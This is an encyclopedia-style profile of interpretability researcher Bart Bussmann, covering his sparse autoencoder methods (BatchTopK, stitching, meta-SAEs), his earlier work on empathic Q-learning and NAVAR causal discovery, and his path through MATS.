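# Bart Bussmann: career and research on interpreting neural networks

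## Who Bart Bussmann is and what sparse autoencoders do

Bart Bussmann is a researcher in mechanistic interpretability, the study of what computations a trained neural network performs, based on its internal activations and parameters. An activation is the vector of numbers a network computes at one layer for one piece of input. Bussmann is best known for two methods of training sparse autoencoders (SAEs), which are small networks that break a language model's activations into concepts a person can name. The methods are BatchTopK, from 2024, and Matryoshka SAEs, whose paper appeared at the machine learning conference ICML in 2025. ML Anthology's bibliography page *Bussmann, Bart* lists four papers from those two years, all on SAEs and all with Neel Nanda as last author. Nanda was his mentor at MATS, a program that pairs new researchers in AI alignment, governance and security with experienced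 ones.

He came to SAEs from elsewhere in machine learning.

| When | Stage | Work |
|---|---|---|
| From 2018 | Student, University of Amsterdam | Papers on robots and on reinforcement learning (training an agent by reward) |
| By 2020 | Researcher at imec, a Belgian research institute | Causal discovery: inferring from data which variables influence which |
| 2023 | Independent, on a grant | Two-month trial of alignment research |
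| Summer 2024 | Scholar at MATS | Comparing SAEs of different sizes; BatchTopK |
| Late 2024 to 2025 | Further SAE research | Matryoshka SAEs; papers at the conferences ICLR and ICML |
| May 2026 | Co-author of a paper listed by MATS | Parameter decomposition: splitting a network's weights, instead of its activations, into simple parts |

The Long-Term Future Fund, a grantmaker in the effective altruism movement, paid for Bussmann's 2023 trial, which he described in *My trial period as an independent alignment researcher*. He first worked hands-on with mechanistic interpretability at a research hackathon run by Apart Research. He later wrote that he "fell in love with it" and now works on it full-time.

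His employment after the summer of 2024 is less clear. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) lists his affiliation as "Independent". The MATS website labels him a "MATS Fellow" in its entry for *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026), but it puts the same label on his papers from 2024 and 2025, so the label does not prove that he held a new fellowship in 2026.

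### Why single neurons are hard to read

A neuron, which is a single entry in a network's activation vector, sometimes corresponds to one concept. More often it is polysemantic, meaning that it responds to several unrelated things. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text, so an observer learns very little from seeing that it is active.

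One suspected cause is superposition, in which a network represents more concepts than it has neurons. Each concept gets its own direction in activation space, a particular combination of many neurons, and these directions overlap a little. The overlap does limited damage as long as few concepts are present at once, and most concepts are absent from most inputs.

Neurons can mix concepts even without superposition. Bricken and colleagues first tried to train models that had none, and still got neurons that mixed concepts. In the toy case they use to explain why, a model has one neuron that is either on or off, and exactly one of four equally common features, A to D, is present at a time. Each feature determines the next token (a word or piece of a word). If the neuron fires only for A, the model predicts perfectly a quarter of the time and otherwise splits its prediction evenly among three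 tokens, for an average loss of ¾ ln 3, about 0.82. If it fires for both A and B, the model always splits its prediction between two tokens, and the loss is only ln 2, about 0.69, so training favors the neuron that mixes features. Bricken and colleagues therefore stopped trying to train a cleaner model and looked for better units in the activations of one that was already trained.

### How a sparse autoencoder works

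An SAE takes an activation vector, rewrites it as a short list of active units, and rebuilds the original vector from that list. The units are called latents, and researchers hope that each one stands for one concept. The number of latents is the dictionary size, which is usually much larger than the length of the activation vector. Bricken and colleagues trained SAEs with 512 to 131,072 latents on 8 billion activation vectors from a layer of 512 neurons.

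The notation here follows Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *SynthSAEBench*. Let *a* be the activation vector. The encoder computes

$$f = \sigma\left(W_{\text{enc}}(a - b_{\text{dec}}) + b_{\text{enc}}\right)$$

The encoder subtracts a fixed offset, $b_{\text{dec}}$, from the activation and multiplies the result by a matrix with one row per latent. Each row acts as a detector, and the better the activation matches it, the higher that latent's score. A second offset, $b_{\text{enc}}$, sets how high the score has to be before the latent counts as present. The activation function σ then determines which scores are kept. In the simplest SAEs it is ReLU, which turns every negative score into zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. The resulting vector *f* holds one number per latent, and most of them should be zero.

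The decoder goes back the other way:

$$\hat{a} = W_{\text{dec}} f + b_{\text{dec}}$$

Each column of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is one latent's direction in activation space. The decoder rebuilds the activation by multiplying each direction by how active its latent is, adding the results and restoring the offset. If three latents are active, only their three directions contribute to the sum.

Training adjusts both matrices and both offsets to make this loss small:

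$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert a - \hat{a} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert f \rVert_1$$

The first term is the reconstruction loss, the squared distance between the original activation and the rebuilt one. On its own, it would be useless for interpretation, because an SAE with more latents than neurons can copy its input perfectly while spreading every concept over hundreds of latents. To prevent this, the second term adds up the sizes of all the latent activations, weighted by λ. Raising λ leaves fewer latents active but makes the reconstruction worse. Researchers report sparsity as L0, the average number of latents active per input.

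Some latents stop firing during training, which leaves part of the dictionary unused. Bricken and colleagues dealt with this by periodically resetting these dead latents to match inputs that the SAE was reconstructing badly. Other designs add a loss term to keep latents in use.

The λ penalty controls sparsity only indirectly. Researchers can't tell beforehand what L0 a given λ will produce, so reaching a chosen L0 takes trial and error. The penalty also weakens latents that should be active, because smaller activations always reduce it. The TopK SAE drops the penalty and instead changes σ to keep the *k* largest latents for each input and set the rest to zero. Suppose five latents have scores of 2.3, 0.1, 1.2, 0.9 and −0.4, and *k* is 2. The first and third keep their scores, and the other three become zero. Researchers therefore set the sparsity directly by choosing *k*, and the loss needs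 only the reconstruction term.

The drawback is that every input gets the same number of active features, whether it is a comma or a dense technical phrase. Bussmann, Leask and Nanda (2024) relaxed this rule in *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders* by applying the limit to a whole batch of inputs instead of to each one.

A low loss does not show that the latents mean anything. Bricken and colleagues looked for a single measure of whether an SAE was working and found none that satisfied them. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso made artificial activations from 16,384 known features so that they could compare an SAE's latents with those features. One design they tested, the Matching Pursuit SAE, reconstructed the activations well without learning the features that had generated them. None of the designs they tested recovered the features perfectly, even though the data was built to fit the assumptions behind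 SAEs. They also cite earlier work on real language models in which SAEs did worse than simple classifiers trained on labelled examples.

### Feature splitting and feature absorption

Two failures in particular run through Bussmann's research, and both have to do with the size of the dictionary.

In feature splitting, a general concept breaks up into several narrower latents as the dictionary grows. In a discussion under Bussmann and Leask's *Stitching SAEs of different sizes* (2024), Bussmann gave an example from GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model. An SAE with 768 latents had one latent for weekdays. An SAE with 49,152 latents, trained on the same layer, instead had separate latents for Monday, Tuesday and so on, and the direction of the single weekday latent was close to their average. Leask and colleagues cite an earlier case, in which a latent for base64 (a way of writing data as plain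 text) split into three, for letters, digits and encoded ASCII characters.

The narrower latents that splitting produces may be good descriptions, but anyone who wants to find or edit "weekday" as a single concept has to collect them all first.

Feature absorption is more misleading. It occurs when a general latent stops firing on cases that a more specific latent has taken over. In *All of Bart Bussmann's Comments + Replies*, Bussmann gives the example of one latent for "starts with E" and another for "elephant". Both should fire on the word "elephant", but after absorption only the elephant latent does, leaving what he calls a "hole" in the other. Someone who inspected the general latent would see it fire on "eagle" and "engine", label it "starts with E", and not know about the exceptions.

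The loss function favors this. Suppose the activation for "elephant" is the sum of two directions of length 1, at right angles, one for the initial letter and one for the animal. Using a separate latent for each direction adds 1 + 1 = 2 to the sparsity penalty. If the elephant latent instead points along the diagonal between them, it can reconstruct the activation alone, equally exactly, at a strength of √2, which lowers the penalty to about 1.41. TopK has no sparsity penalty, but merging the two directions into one latent still frees one of the *k* places for another latent.

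The same thing can happen with any concept that sits inside a broader one. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso give the example of golden retriever, dog and animal. A small dictionary has room only for concepts that come up often, so it may represent "animal" and miss the breed. Leask and colleagues mention a larger SAE with latents for individual chemical elements that a smaller one did not represent at all, which is a good reason to want a big dictionary. But once "golden retriever" has its own latent, also activating "dog" and "animal" makes the representation less sparse, and the SAE can avoid this by including the general concepts in the specific latent.

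In *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025) describe the outcome as missing or warped high-level features. The dictionary size of an ordinary SAE therefore determines which level of description it captures poorly. The paper's Matryoshka design trains nested dictionaries of increasing size together to avoid this tradeoff.

### MATS and Neel Nanda's stream

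Bussmann's first SAE papers came out of MATS (ML Alignment & Theory Scholars), a program that began in late 2021. Participants work in streams, each led by one or more mentors with a research agenda. Bussmann was in the summer 2024 cohort, MATS 6.0, whose applicants could choose among 40 mentors, according to one applicant's account, *My experience applying to MATS 6.0*. MATS sorted the mentors into six tracks, from cooperative AI to value alignment. The interpretability track included Nanda and Lee Sharkey, then at the research organisation Apollo Research. Bussmann worked in Nanda's stream with Patrick Leask, a doctoral candidate at Durham University. *Showing SAE Latents Are Not Atomic Using Meta-SAEs* (Bussmann, Pearce and colleagues, 2024) also credits Sharkey's stream.

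The main phase lasted ten weeks, from 17 June to 23 August, in Berkeley, California. In its *Program Overview*, MATS promised each scholar one or two hours a week with a mentor and more frequent contact by message. Scholars wrote a research plan about a month in and presented their results at the end. AI Safety Support, a separate charity, offered a $12,000 stipend.

An optional extension ran from 9 September to 20 December, in Berkeley or London. According to MATS's *Frequently Asked Questions*, scholars needed the program's endorsement to take part, which usually followed the mentor's judgment, and outside funding, for which they had to apply midway through the summer.

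The program has since grown longer and better funded, and it now calls its participants fellows. The main phase lasts 12 weeks and the extension 6 to 12 months. For the cohort that starts on 19 January 2027, MATS offers a $19,200 stipend, $24,000 of computing and free housing. Its seven tracks now include biosecurity and systems security. Applicants complete a general application and central evaluations, then mentors review and rank them. The extension is now funded, and MATS's *Summer 2026* page lists a recent acceptance rate of roughly 80% for fellows who apply to it.

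Nanda leads the mechanistic interpretability team at Google DeepMind. Before that, according to MATS's *AI Interpretability* page, he worked on mechanistic interpretability at Anthropic and as an independent researcher. He has long run admissions to his MATS stream separately from the rest of the program. Many mentors in 2024 chose people through written questions and interviews, according to an applicant whom twelve of them invited to interview. Nanda commented on that applicant's account that his own process relied heavily on a work task and had no interviews.

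Nanda's application deadline that year was 12 April, five days after the general one. Applicants who passed the task entered a four-week training phase, and only some of them went on to the ten weeks in Berkeley. MATS expected participants to receive $4,800 for the four weeks even if Nanda turned them down, and encouraged those he rejected to try again. In the previous round, the training phase had been two weeks of study followed by a two-week research sprint in pairs. The sprint informed the final choice, so candidates had to produce research twice before getting a place. Bussmann does not appear to have published his own application.

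Nanda has kept the same arrangement but made it longer. DMANET's *Neel Nanda's MATS Summer 2026 Applications Open!* (2025), a notice on an academic mailing list, announced a five-week online exploration phase for about 32 candidates, from whom he would again pick a smaller group for the full program.

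## Research before sparse autoencoders, 2018 to early 2024

Bussmann's first paper came out in 2018, six years before his first on SAEs, and none of his academic work from before 2024 is about language models. Two bibliographies, dblp and one other, list the papers on robots, reinforcement learning and causal discovery under the same author as the SAE papers.

A 2019 paper lists a student email address for Bussmann at the University of Amsterdam but doesn't mention a degree. By 2020 his address was at IDLab, a research group of the University of Antwerp and imec. No public page appears to state what degree he took or when he joined and left imec. Papers from his time there kept coming out until 2024, so their dates don't show when he left.

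### Robots and the golden rule

The earliest paper on Bussmann's dblp page is *Benefits of Social Learning in Physical Robots*, from a 2018 IEEE conference on computational intelligence. In social learning, robots learn from one another as well as from their own trial and error. Bussmann was the second of eight authors, after Jacqueline Heinerman.

Heinerman, of VU University Amsterdam, also worked on the first paper Bussmann led, with Joel Lehman of Uber AI Labs. They presented it in 2019 at an AI safety workshop at IJCAI, a large AI conference, so Bussmann was interested in safety four years before his trial as an alignment researcher.

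*Towards Empathic Deep Q-Learning* (Bussmann, Heinerman and Lehman, 2019) deals with harmful side effects. Someone who rewards a robot for cleaning a room may forget to add that it shouldn't vacuum the cat, and no designer can list every such harm in advance. Bussmann and his coauthors proposed that the robot work out some of these harms from its own experience. If it has learned that being hit is bad for itself, it can assume that being hit is also bad for the cat.

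Their method builds on the Deep Q-Network (DQN), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. A DQN trains a neural network to estimate *Q(s, a)*, the total future reward to expect after taking action *a* in state *s*, with later rewards counting for less. After each action, the agent receives a reward *r* and sees the next state *s′*. It then adjusts its estimate towards the target

$$y = r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s', a')$$

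where γ is the discount on later rewards. Empathic DQN keeps this network and adds a second one, which chooses the actions. To train the second network, the program takes the new state and swaps the positions of the robot and the other agent. It then asks the first network how good this imagined state, *s*<sup>emp</sup>, would be for the robot. The second network's target is a weighted average:

$$y^{\text{emp}} = \beta\, y + (1-\beta)\,\gamma \max_{a'} Q(s^{\text{emp}}, a')$$

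The weight β sets how selfish the robot is. At 1 the method reduces to an ordinary DQN, and at 0 the robot's choices depend only on its estimate of the other agent's future.

For example, one move might be worth 10 to the robot but leave the cat in a position where the robot itself would expect a future worth only 2. Another might be worth 9 to the robot and leave the cat in a position worth 8. A fully selfish robot picks the first move. With β at 0.5, the moves score 6 and 8.5, so the robot picks the second and gives up a little of its own reward to keep the cat out of danger.

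Bussmann and colleagues tested this in two small grid worlds, with five training runs for each setting. In the first, a robot shared a room with a cat that moved at random. The robot earned 1 point for every step it stayed operational, up to 500 steps. When the two collided, the one that had been above or to the right harmed the other. The episode ended if the robot was harmed, while a harmed cat left the room. Since the cat was the only danger, the reward encouraged the robot to get rid of it, and the more selfish robots did so more often. The less selfish ones learned more slowly and survived for less time at first, but eventually learned to survive without harming the cat.

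The second world contained a robot, a human moving at random, and nine batteries. The first battery an agent collected was worth 1.0, the second 0.9, and each later one 0.1 less than the one before. One agent taking all nine would earn 5.4, while two agents splitting them five and four would earn a total of 7.4. Selfish robots hoarded the batteries. Rewards were most equal at a selfishness of 0.5, and at 0.25 the robot took fewer batteries than the human.

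Both worlds suit the method because the cat and the human gain and lose from the same things as the robot. That assumption can fail elsewhere. For example, a robot may benefit from plugging itself into a wall socket, but a cat would not. The program also gave the robot the other agent's location even when that agent was out of view, and the swap was hand-coded. An ordinary DQN with a 100-point penalty for harming the cat also reduced the harm, so the advantage of the empathic version is that nobody has to think of the penalty first.

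Bussmann and colleagues suggested variations based on other moral rules. A robot could consider only the harms it would want to avoid, or it could learn what the other agent actually wants. With several other agents, it could average their imagined values or look only at whoever is worst off.

### Causal discovery at imec

At IDLab, Bussmann turned to working out which variables in a system influence which others, using only a record of how they changed over time. Climate scientists and geneticists often face this problem because they can't run the experiment that would settle the question. With Jannes Nys and Steven Latré, he developed a method called NAVAR, which they posted in 2020 and published at the Discovery Science conference in 2021.

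NAVAR is a method for finding Granger causes. One variable Granger-causes another if its past improves predictions of the other, even when the past of every other variable in the data is available. Because this definition is based on prediction, a hidden common cause can make one variable appear to cause another. If rain raises one river a day before another, the first river will seem to make the second rise unless the data includes the rain. NAVAR assumes that no such hidden causes exist.

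The usual tool, vector autoregression (VAR), predicts each variable as a weighted sum of past values. It can miss relationships that are not straight lines. An ordinary neural network can learn such relationships, but it mixes all its inputs together, and then it is hard to tell which of them mattered. Bussmann, Nys and Latré (2020), in *Neural Additive Vector Autoregression Models for Causal Discovery in Time Series*, kept the neural networks but gave each variable its own:

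$$X_t^{(j)} = b_j + \sum_{i=1}^{N} f_{ij}\left(X_{t-K:t-1}^{(i)}\right) + \eta_t^{(j)}$$

Here the value of variable *j* at time *t* is a constant, plus one contribution from each of the *N* variables, plus noise. The function $f_{ij}$ computes the contribution of variable *i* from its last *K* values, and it can be as complicated as the network allows. Because the contributions are only added together, it is easy to see how much each variable added to a prediction.

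A large contribution is not evidence of influence if it never changes. If variable *i* adds 0.5 to the prediction at every step, it is acting as a constant, and its past values make no difference. NAVAR therefore scores a possible link by how much the contribution varies over time:

$$\text{score}(i \to j) = \text{std}\left(c_{K+1}^{\,i \to j}, \ldots, c_T^{\,i \to j}\right)$$

where $c_t^{\,i \to j}$ is the contribution at time *t*, *T* is the last time step and std is the standard deviation. All variables are first put on the same scale to make the scores comparable. Earlier neural methods had often trained one model with a variable and another without it, which becomes slow when there are many variables. NAVAR needs only one fit.

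Training minimises the prediction error plus a penalty on the absolute size of the contributions, which pushes weak links towards zero. The simplest SAEs use the same kind of penalty to keep most latents inactive.

Bussmann and colleagues first tried the method on invented data, where they knew the true relationships between variables. With three variables linked by functions such as a cosine and an absolute value, the learned contributions closely followed the true curves. In another test, one variable depended on the other's values from three, four and five steps earlier. The causal score rose when they gave the trained model the values from those steps, and barely changed when they added steps with no real effect.

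They then compared NAVAR with other methods on CauseMe, a benchmark platform for causal discovery. They measured AUROC, the chance that a method scores a randomly chosen true link above a randomly chosen false one. Random guessing gets 0.5 and a perfect ranking gets 1. Two of the other methods, SELVAR and SLARAC, are refinements of linear VAR that had won a climate competition at the 2019 NeurIPS conference.

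| Data | NAVAR | SELVAR | SLARAC | VAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic, nonlinear, 3 variables | 0.86 | 0.88 | 0.74 | 0.72 |
| Synthetic, nonlinear, 20 variables | 0.89 | 0.85 | 0.78 | 0.66 |
| Climate, linear | 0.80 | 0.81 | 0.95 | 0.80 |
| Weather | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.79 |
| River flow, real measurements | 0.94 | 0.87 | 0.93 | 0.71 |

NAVAR did best on the larger nonlinear problems, where most other methods got worse as the number of variables grew. It also came first on the real river data, though only by 0.01. On the linear climate data, SLARAC beat it easily, and Bussmann and colleagues suggested that NAVAR may be slightly too flexible for such cases.

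DREAM3, a harder test, simulates the activity of 100 genes in *E. coli* or yeast. Each of its five networks has 46 recordings of only 21 time steps each. NAVAR scored highest on all five, with scores from 0.597 to 0.715, while the best competing method on each network scored between 0.557 and 0.666. On two of the yeast networks, NAVAR scored only about 0.60, not far above guessing.

NAVAR's additive design also prevents it from detecting the influence of two variables that matter only in combination, because neither has a contribution of its own. For example, if a third variable is the product of two independent variables that average zero, knowing only one of the two doesn't help predict the third. NAVAR can represent such combinations among past values of the same variable, but not between different variables.

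The European Union paid for this work through FutureArctic, a project that ran from June 2019 to May 2023, according to the University of Antwerp's *future arctic*. Its researchers studied a site in Iceland where underground heat warms the soil by different amounts, giving them a preview of a warmer Arctic, according to CORDIS's *Climate change impact on Arctic ecosystems*. The project also aimed to train early-stage researchers, but the NAVAR paper doesn't give Bussmann's position.

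He also did applied work, co-writing a 2023 paper on software that picks out plant roots in photographs (listed among the project's publications in CORDIS's *A glimpse into the Arctic future*). *Inferring the relationship between soil temperature and the normalized difference vegetation index* (Mortier, Hamedpour and colleagues, 2024), which lists Bussmann as third author, uses machine learning to relate soil temperature to a measure of how green the vegetation is.

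### A hackathon and a two-month trial

In a comment on the funding site Manifund, Bussmann says an Apart Research hackathon got him started in interpretability, but he doesn't say which one. It was probably a mechanistic interpretability event held from 20 to 23 January 2023 as part of the Alignment Jam series. Apart Research had co-hosted an earlier event in the series, *The Interpretability Hackathon*. Neel Nanda, later Bussmann's mentor at MATS, spoke at the January event and offered participants a list of more than 200 research ideas.

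Bussmann, Litborn and colleagues entered a project on a neural network that reverses lists. The feedback was encouraging but included two criticisms. Reversing lists of a fixed length is very easy, since the network only has to match positions, so it mattered whether they had varied the length. The network was also much bigger than the task required, which made it harder to interpret.

Later that year, Bussmann used a two-month grant from the Long-Term Future Fund to find out whether independent alignment research suited him. He moved between subfields, working on an open problem in each for a week or two, and tracked how hopeful he felt and how much progress he made.

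He liked the freedom and decided to continue. Contributing was easier than he had expected, and coding experiments took less time, but choosing the next step and writing up results took much longer. He thought he should have spent more time with pen and paper. With nobody to tell him, he also found it hard to judge whether he had done enough or should drop a project. Moving from home to a desk in a local effective altruism office helped a lot in the second month. He had worked alone because the trial was so short, but planned to collaborate in future.

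After the first month, Bussmann applied for a Lightspeed Grant to keep going, but was turned down. He had no income until he could find another grant, so he signed up to deliver food. He also planned to enter the Trojan Detection Challenge, a competition with prize money.

In June 2023 Bussmann posted *60+ Possible Futures*, a list of scenarios for how AI development might turn out. Including a scenario does not mean he thought it likely.

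### How a small network adds

In July 2023 Bussmann published an analysis of a problem from Nanda's list about modular addition, which works like adding hours on a clock. The count starts again from zero at a fixed number, in this case 113. Nanda and colleagues had already shown that a small transformer, the type of network behind language models, learns to do this by representing the numbers as sines and cosines, combining them with trigonometric identities and converting the result back into a number. Bussmann wanted to know whether a simpler network would learn the same method.

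His network had a single hidden layer of 100 neurons. It received two numbers, *a* and *b*, each between 0 and 112, and had to give their sum *c*. He trained it on 80% of the 12,769 possible pairs, and it was also almost perfect on the rest, so it had not just memorised the answers.

When he plotted the weights into a neuron, he saw waves. The weights for *a* followed a cosine curve, and so did the weights for *b*, with the same frequency and height but usually a different starting point. From this he proposed a formula for the score that the whole network gives to each possible answer *c*:

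$$\text{logit}(c) \propto \sum_i \text{ReLU}\Big(u_i\big[\cos(w_i a + s_i) + \cos(w_i b + t_i)\big]\Big)\Big(v_i\cos(w_i c + s_i + t_i) + o_i\Big)$$

The sum runs over the neurons, and for each one *w* is the frequency, *s* and *t* are the starting points of the two waves, and *u*, *v* and *o* set heights and an offset. A neuron is most active when both input waves are near their peaks, and it then raises the scores of the answers where a third wave peaks. For example, a neuron might respond when *a* leaves a remainder of about 1 after division by 5 and *b* leaves about 2. It would then raise the scores of answers that leave about 3.

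A single neuron raises the scores of many wrong answers along with the right one. Neurons with other frequencies raise the scores of different wrong answers, but they tend to raise the correct sum's score too, so it gets the highest total. Wrapping around at 113 causes no errors when the waves repeat exactly every 113 numbers.

Bussmann checked the formula's prediction that a neuron's output weights form a wave with the same frequency as its input weights, and a starting point equal to the sum of the two input waves' starting points. The trained network matched this closely. He then replaced the weights of real neurons with the fitted curves. With more than 90% of the neurons replaced this way, the network still got over 80% of the answers right, compared with less than 1% for random guessing. The curves therefore capture most of what the neurons do, although the lost accuracy means that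 they leave something out.

For the last test he chose frequencies and starting points at random instead of training a network, put them into the formula and counted how often the correct sum got the highest score. With 256 random neurons the accuracy was above 95%, and with 512 it was perfect. This shows that the formula can do modular addition. The evidence that the trained network uses it comes from the other two tests.

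The transformer had relied on a few particular frequencies, whereas Bussmann's network used a wide range. He ended by asking whether software could find such formulas automatically.

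## The MATS projects of 2024: BatchTopK, stitching and meta-SAEs

Bussmann and Leask began the main phase of MATS in June 2024 and posted their first joint result within a month. Neither appears to have explained how they came to work together. Nanda had candidates do their trial research in pairs in his previous round, so Bussmann and Leask may have met that way.

They published four posts that summer on the Alignment Forum, a site for AI alignment research. The last came out a day after the main phase ended.

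| Posted in 2024 | Subject | People | Later paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13 July | Stitching | Bussmann and Leask, contributing equally | NeurIPS workshop 2024; part of the ICLR 2025 paper |
| 20 July | BatchTopK | Posted by Bussmann; Leask and Nanda co-wrote the paper | NeurIPS workshop 2024 |
| Between 20 July and 24 August | Calendar latents | Leask, Bussmann and Nanda | – |
| 24 August | Meta-SAEs | Bussmann, Michael Pearce and Leask as joint first authors, with Joseph Bloom, Lee Sharkey and Nanda | Part of the ICLR 2025 paper |

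Curt Tigges and Noura Al Moubayed joined for the stitching paper and the ICLR paper. Bloom and Tigges were at Decode Research, Al Moubayed was in Leask's department at Durham, and Pearce was independent. The ICLR paper lists Leask and Bussmann as equal contributors but does not specify what each of the other six did. Bloom also commented on the BatchTopK experiments, and AI Safety Support funded Bussmann and Leask's work on them.

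### Stitching: what a larger SAE adds

A larger SAE usually reconstructs activations better than a smaller one. It may have learned concepts that the smaller SAE lacks, or split the same concepts into finer pieces, as in feature splitting. To find out how much of each was happening, Bussmann and Leask trained eight SAEs on GPT-2 Small, doubling the dictionary size each time from 768 to 98,304. All eight used activations from layer 8 of the residual stream, the running vector that each layer adds to.

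They compared latents by the cosine similarity of their decoder directions, which is 1 when two directions are the same and 0 when they are at right angles. A latent for the word "with" in the 1,536-latent SAE had a similarity of 0.99 to one in the 768-latent SAE. A latent for "make sure" had no counterpart, as its closest matches had a similarity of only about 0.3.

To check whether the smaller SAE was really missing something, they inserted latents into it one at a time:

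$$\hat{x}_{\text{stitched}} = \hat{x}_{\text{small}} + f_i(x)\, W_i^{\text{dec}}$$

Here $f_i(x)$ is the activation of latent *i* of the larger SAE on the input, and $W_i^{\text{dec}}$ is its decoder direction. The sum comes closer to the original activation if the smaller SAE lacks the information this latent represents, but includes that information twice if the smaller SAE already has it.

For example, suppose an activation contains 2 units of the "make sure" direction and the smaller SAE reconstructs none of them. Inserting a "make sure" latent at a strength of 2 removes the error. But if the smaller SAE has already reconstructed 2 units of "with", inserting another "with" latent at the same strength brings the total to 4 and creates an error of 2.

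Latents with a similarity below about 0.7 almost always reduced the error, while more similar ones tended to increase it. Bussmann and Leask called the first group novel latents and the second reconstruction latents. Overall, they classified about 35% of the latents as novel and 65% as reconstruction latents. The 1,536-latent SAE had 657 novel latents, and adding all of them to the 768-latent SAE cut its error by almost 10%.

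Bussmann and Leask admitted that they had chosen the 0.7 cutoff somewhat arbitrarily, and Leask and colleagues used 0.4 when they repeated the test on Gemma 2 2B, a Google model. But random differences between training runs do not fully explain the novel latents in larger SAEs. When Leask and colleagues compared GPT-2 SAEs of the same size, 94% of latents had a counterpart above the 0.7 cutoff.

Reconstruction latents have to replace their counterparts, because keeping both would count the same information twice. In the weekday case, the latents for Monday, Tuesday and so on replace the general weekday latent. Most of these swaps slightly increased the error but reduced the number of active latents. The researchers could move gradually from one SAE size to the next by adding the novel latents and then swapping the rest.

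Bussmann and Leask also built "Frankenstein" SAEs by collecting novel latents from SAEs of several sizes and retraining the decoder. One with 40,214 latents reconstructed activations better than the ordinary SAE with 98,304. The comparison was unfair because the stitched SAEs had far more latents active at a time. One with 10,485 latents had an L0 of 109.7, compared with 44.1 for an ordinary SAE with 12,288.

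A commenter advised judging error and L0 together, since an SAE can always lower its error by using more latents. One author agreed that stitching was not necessarily a good way to improve that tradeoff, but argued that L0 is mainly a proxy for how interpretable the latents are, and that stitching doesn't change their interpretability.

In *Calendar feature geometry in GPT-2 layer 8 residual stream*, Leask, Bussmann and Nanda studied how related latents are arranged. The largest SAE had ten weekday latents, seven for single days and three that fired on every day of the week. The two directions along which the calendar-year latents differed most also put many other latents in rough historical order, with Saddam Hussein before Barack Obama and Obama before Donald Trump. The order had mistakes, such as placing "medieval" and "fascism" at about the same time. The researchers could not interpret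 the arrangement of most of the other groups they examined.

### BatchTopK

The stitching results also did not entirely fit the usual account of feature splitting. Some latents in a larger SAE resembled several latents in the smaller one, as if the larger SAE had merged them.

Leask and colleagues illustrate why this might happen with three colors and three shapes. A small SAE can learn six latents, one for each color and each shape, and use two of them to represent a blue square. A larger SAE can learn nine latents, one for each combination, and represent the blue square with only one. This is sparser, so training favors it, even though the "blue square" latent represents nothing beyond "blue" and "square".

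To test whether real latents were combinations like this, the researchers wanted to break them into an average of about four parts each, with the number varying between latents. A TopK SAE would give every latent the same number of parts. Other designs worked poorly with so few parts or needed tuning to reach the right number. Leask and colleagues presented BatchTopK as their solution in the version of the ICLR paper they submitted for review, and later moved it to its own paper.

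BatchTopK also works on ordinary model activations, and that was how Bussmann (2024), in *BatchTopK*, first presented it. For a batch of *n* inputs, it keeps the *n* × *k* largest latent activations in the whole batch and sets the rest to zero. Suppose *k* is 2 and the batch contains two inputs:

| Input | Latent activations | TopK keeps | BatchTopK keeps |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9, 0.8, 0.7, 0.1 | 0.9, 0.8 | 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 |
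| B | 0.6, 0.2, 0.1, 0.05 | 0.6, 0.2 | 0.6 |

Both methods keep four activations, an average of two per input. But TopK throws away a 0.7 from A and keeps a 0.2 from B, while BatchTopK keeps the four largest across both inputs.

This creates a problem once training is over, because the result for one input depends on the others in its batch. If B shared a batch with an input whose activations were 0.95, 0.9, 0.85 and 0.7, it would have no active latents at all. After training, BatchTopK therefore uses a fixed threshold:

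$$\theta = \mathbb{E}_X\left[\min\{z_{ij}(X) \mid z_{ij}(X) > 0\}\right]$$

Here $z_{ij}(X)$ is the activation of latent *j* on input *i* in batch *X*, after BatchTopK has removed the small activations. The threshold θ is the smallest remaining activation in each batch (0.6 in the example), averaged over many batches. A latent then counts as active if its activation exceeds θ, regardless of what else is in the batch.

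The threshold slightly improved reconstruction and made the finished SAE almost the same as a JumpReLU SAE, a design that Nanda and others published while Bussmann was writing his post. JumpReLU learns a separate threshold for each latent, while BatchTopK uses one for all of them. Applying the BatchTopK rule to an SAE trained with TopK worked badly, so the benefit depends on using the rule during training.

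In *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders*, Bussmann, Leask and Nanda (2024) compared the three designs on GPT-2 Small and Gemma 2 2B. They trained each SAE on a billion tokens, with *k* set to 16, 32 or 64. They measured each SAE's reconstruction error and how much worse the language model predicted text when they replaced its activations with the reconstructions.

BatchTopK had a lower reconstruction error than TopK and harmed the model's predictions less, on both GPT-2 Small and Gemma 2 2B. It also beat JumpReLU on both measures on GPT-2 Small. On Gemma 2 2B, its reconstruction error was lower than JumpReLU's at every *k*, but it harmed predictions less only when *k* was 16, so a lower reconstruction error did not always mean less harm to predictions. BatchTopK was easier to set up than JumpReLU because researchers can choose the average number of active latents directly instead of reaching it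 by trial and error.

The SAEs used the flexibility, activating a single latent on some inputs and more than 80 on others. Many of the inputs with few active latents were the marker at the start of each text, which carries almost no information. TopK with *k* set to 32 would still activate 32 latents on it.

In the original post, Bussmann warned that the result came from a single set of experiments and might be a fluke, and did not plan to take it much further. The later tests on Gemma made a fluke less likely. But Bussmann and colleagues did not directly assess whether people could interpret the latents. They expected the latents to be about as interpretable as those from TopK because the designs are so similar.

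### Meta-SAEs: taking latents apart

Bussmann, Pearce and Leask used BatchTopK to look for smaller parts inside the latents of an existing SAE. Each latent has a decoder direction, which is a vector of the same length as a model activation, so another SAE can be trained on those directions. They called this second SAE a meta-SAE and its units meta-latents. It approximates each decoder direction as a sum of a few shared ones:

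$$W_i^{\text{dec}} \approx \sum_j m_{ij} D_j + b$$

$D_j$ is the direction of meta-latent *j*, $m_{ij}$ is its strength in latent *i*, and *b* is an offset. The meta-SAE was trained only on the 49,152 decoder directions of one GPT-2 SAE, with 2,000 passes over them and no text. It had only 2,304 meta-latents, too few for each latent to have its own, so it had to learn directions that many latents shared. On average, it used four meta-latents per latent.

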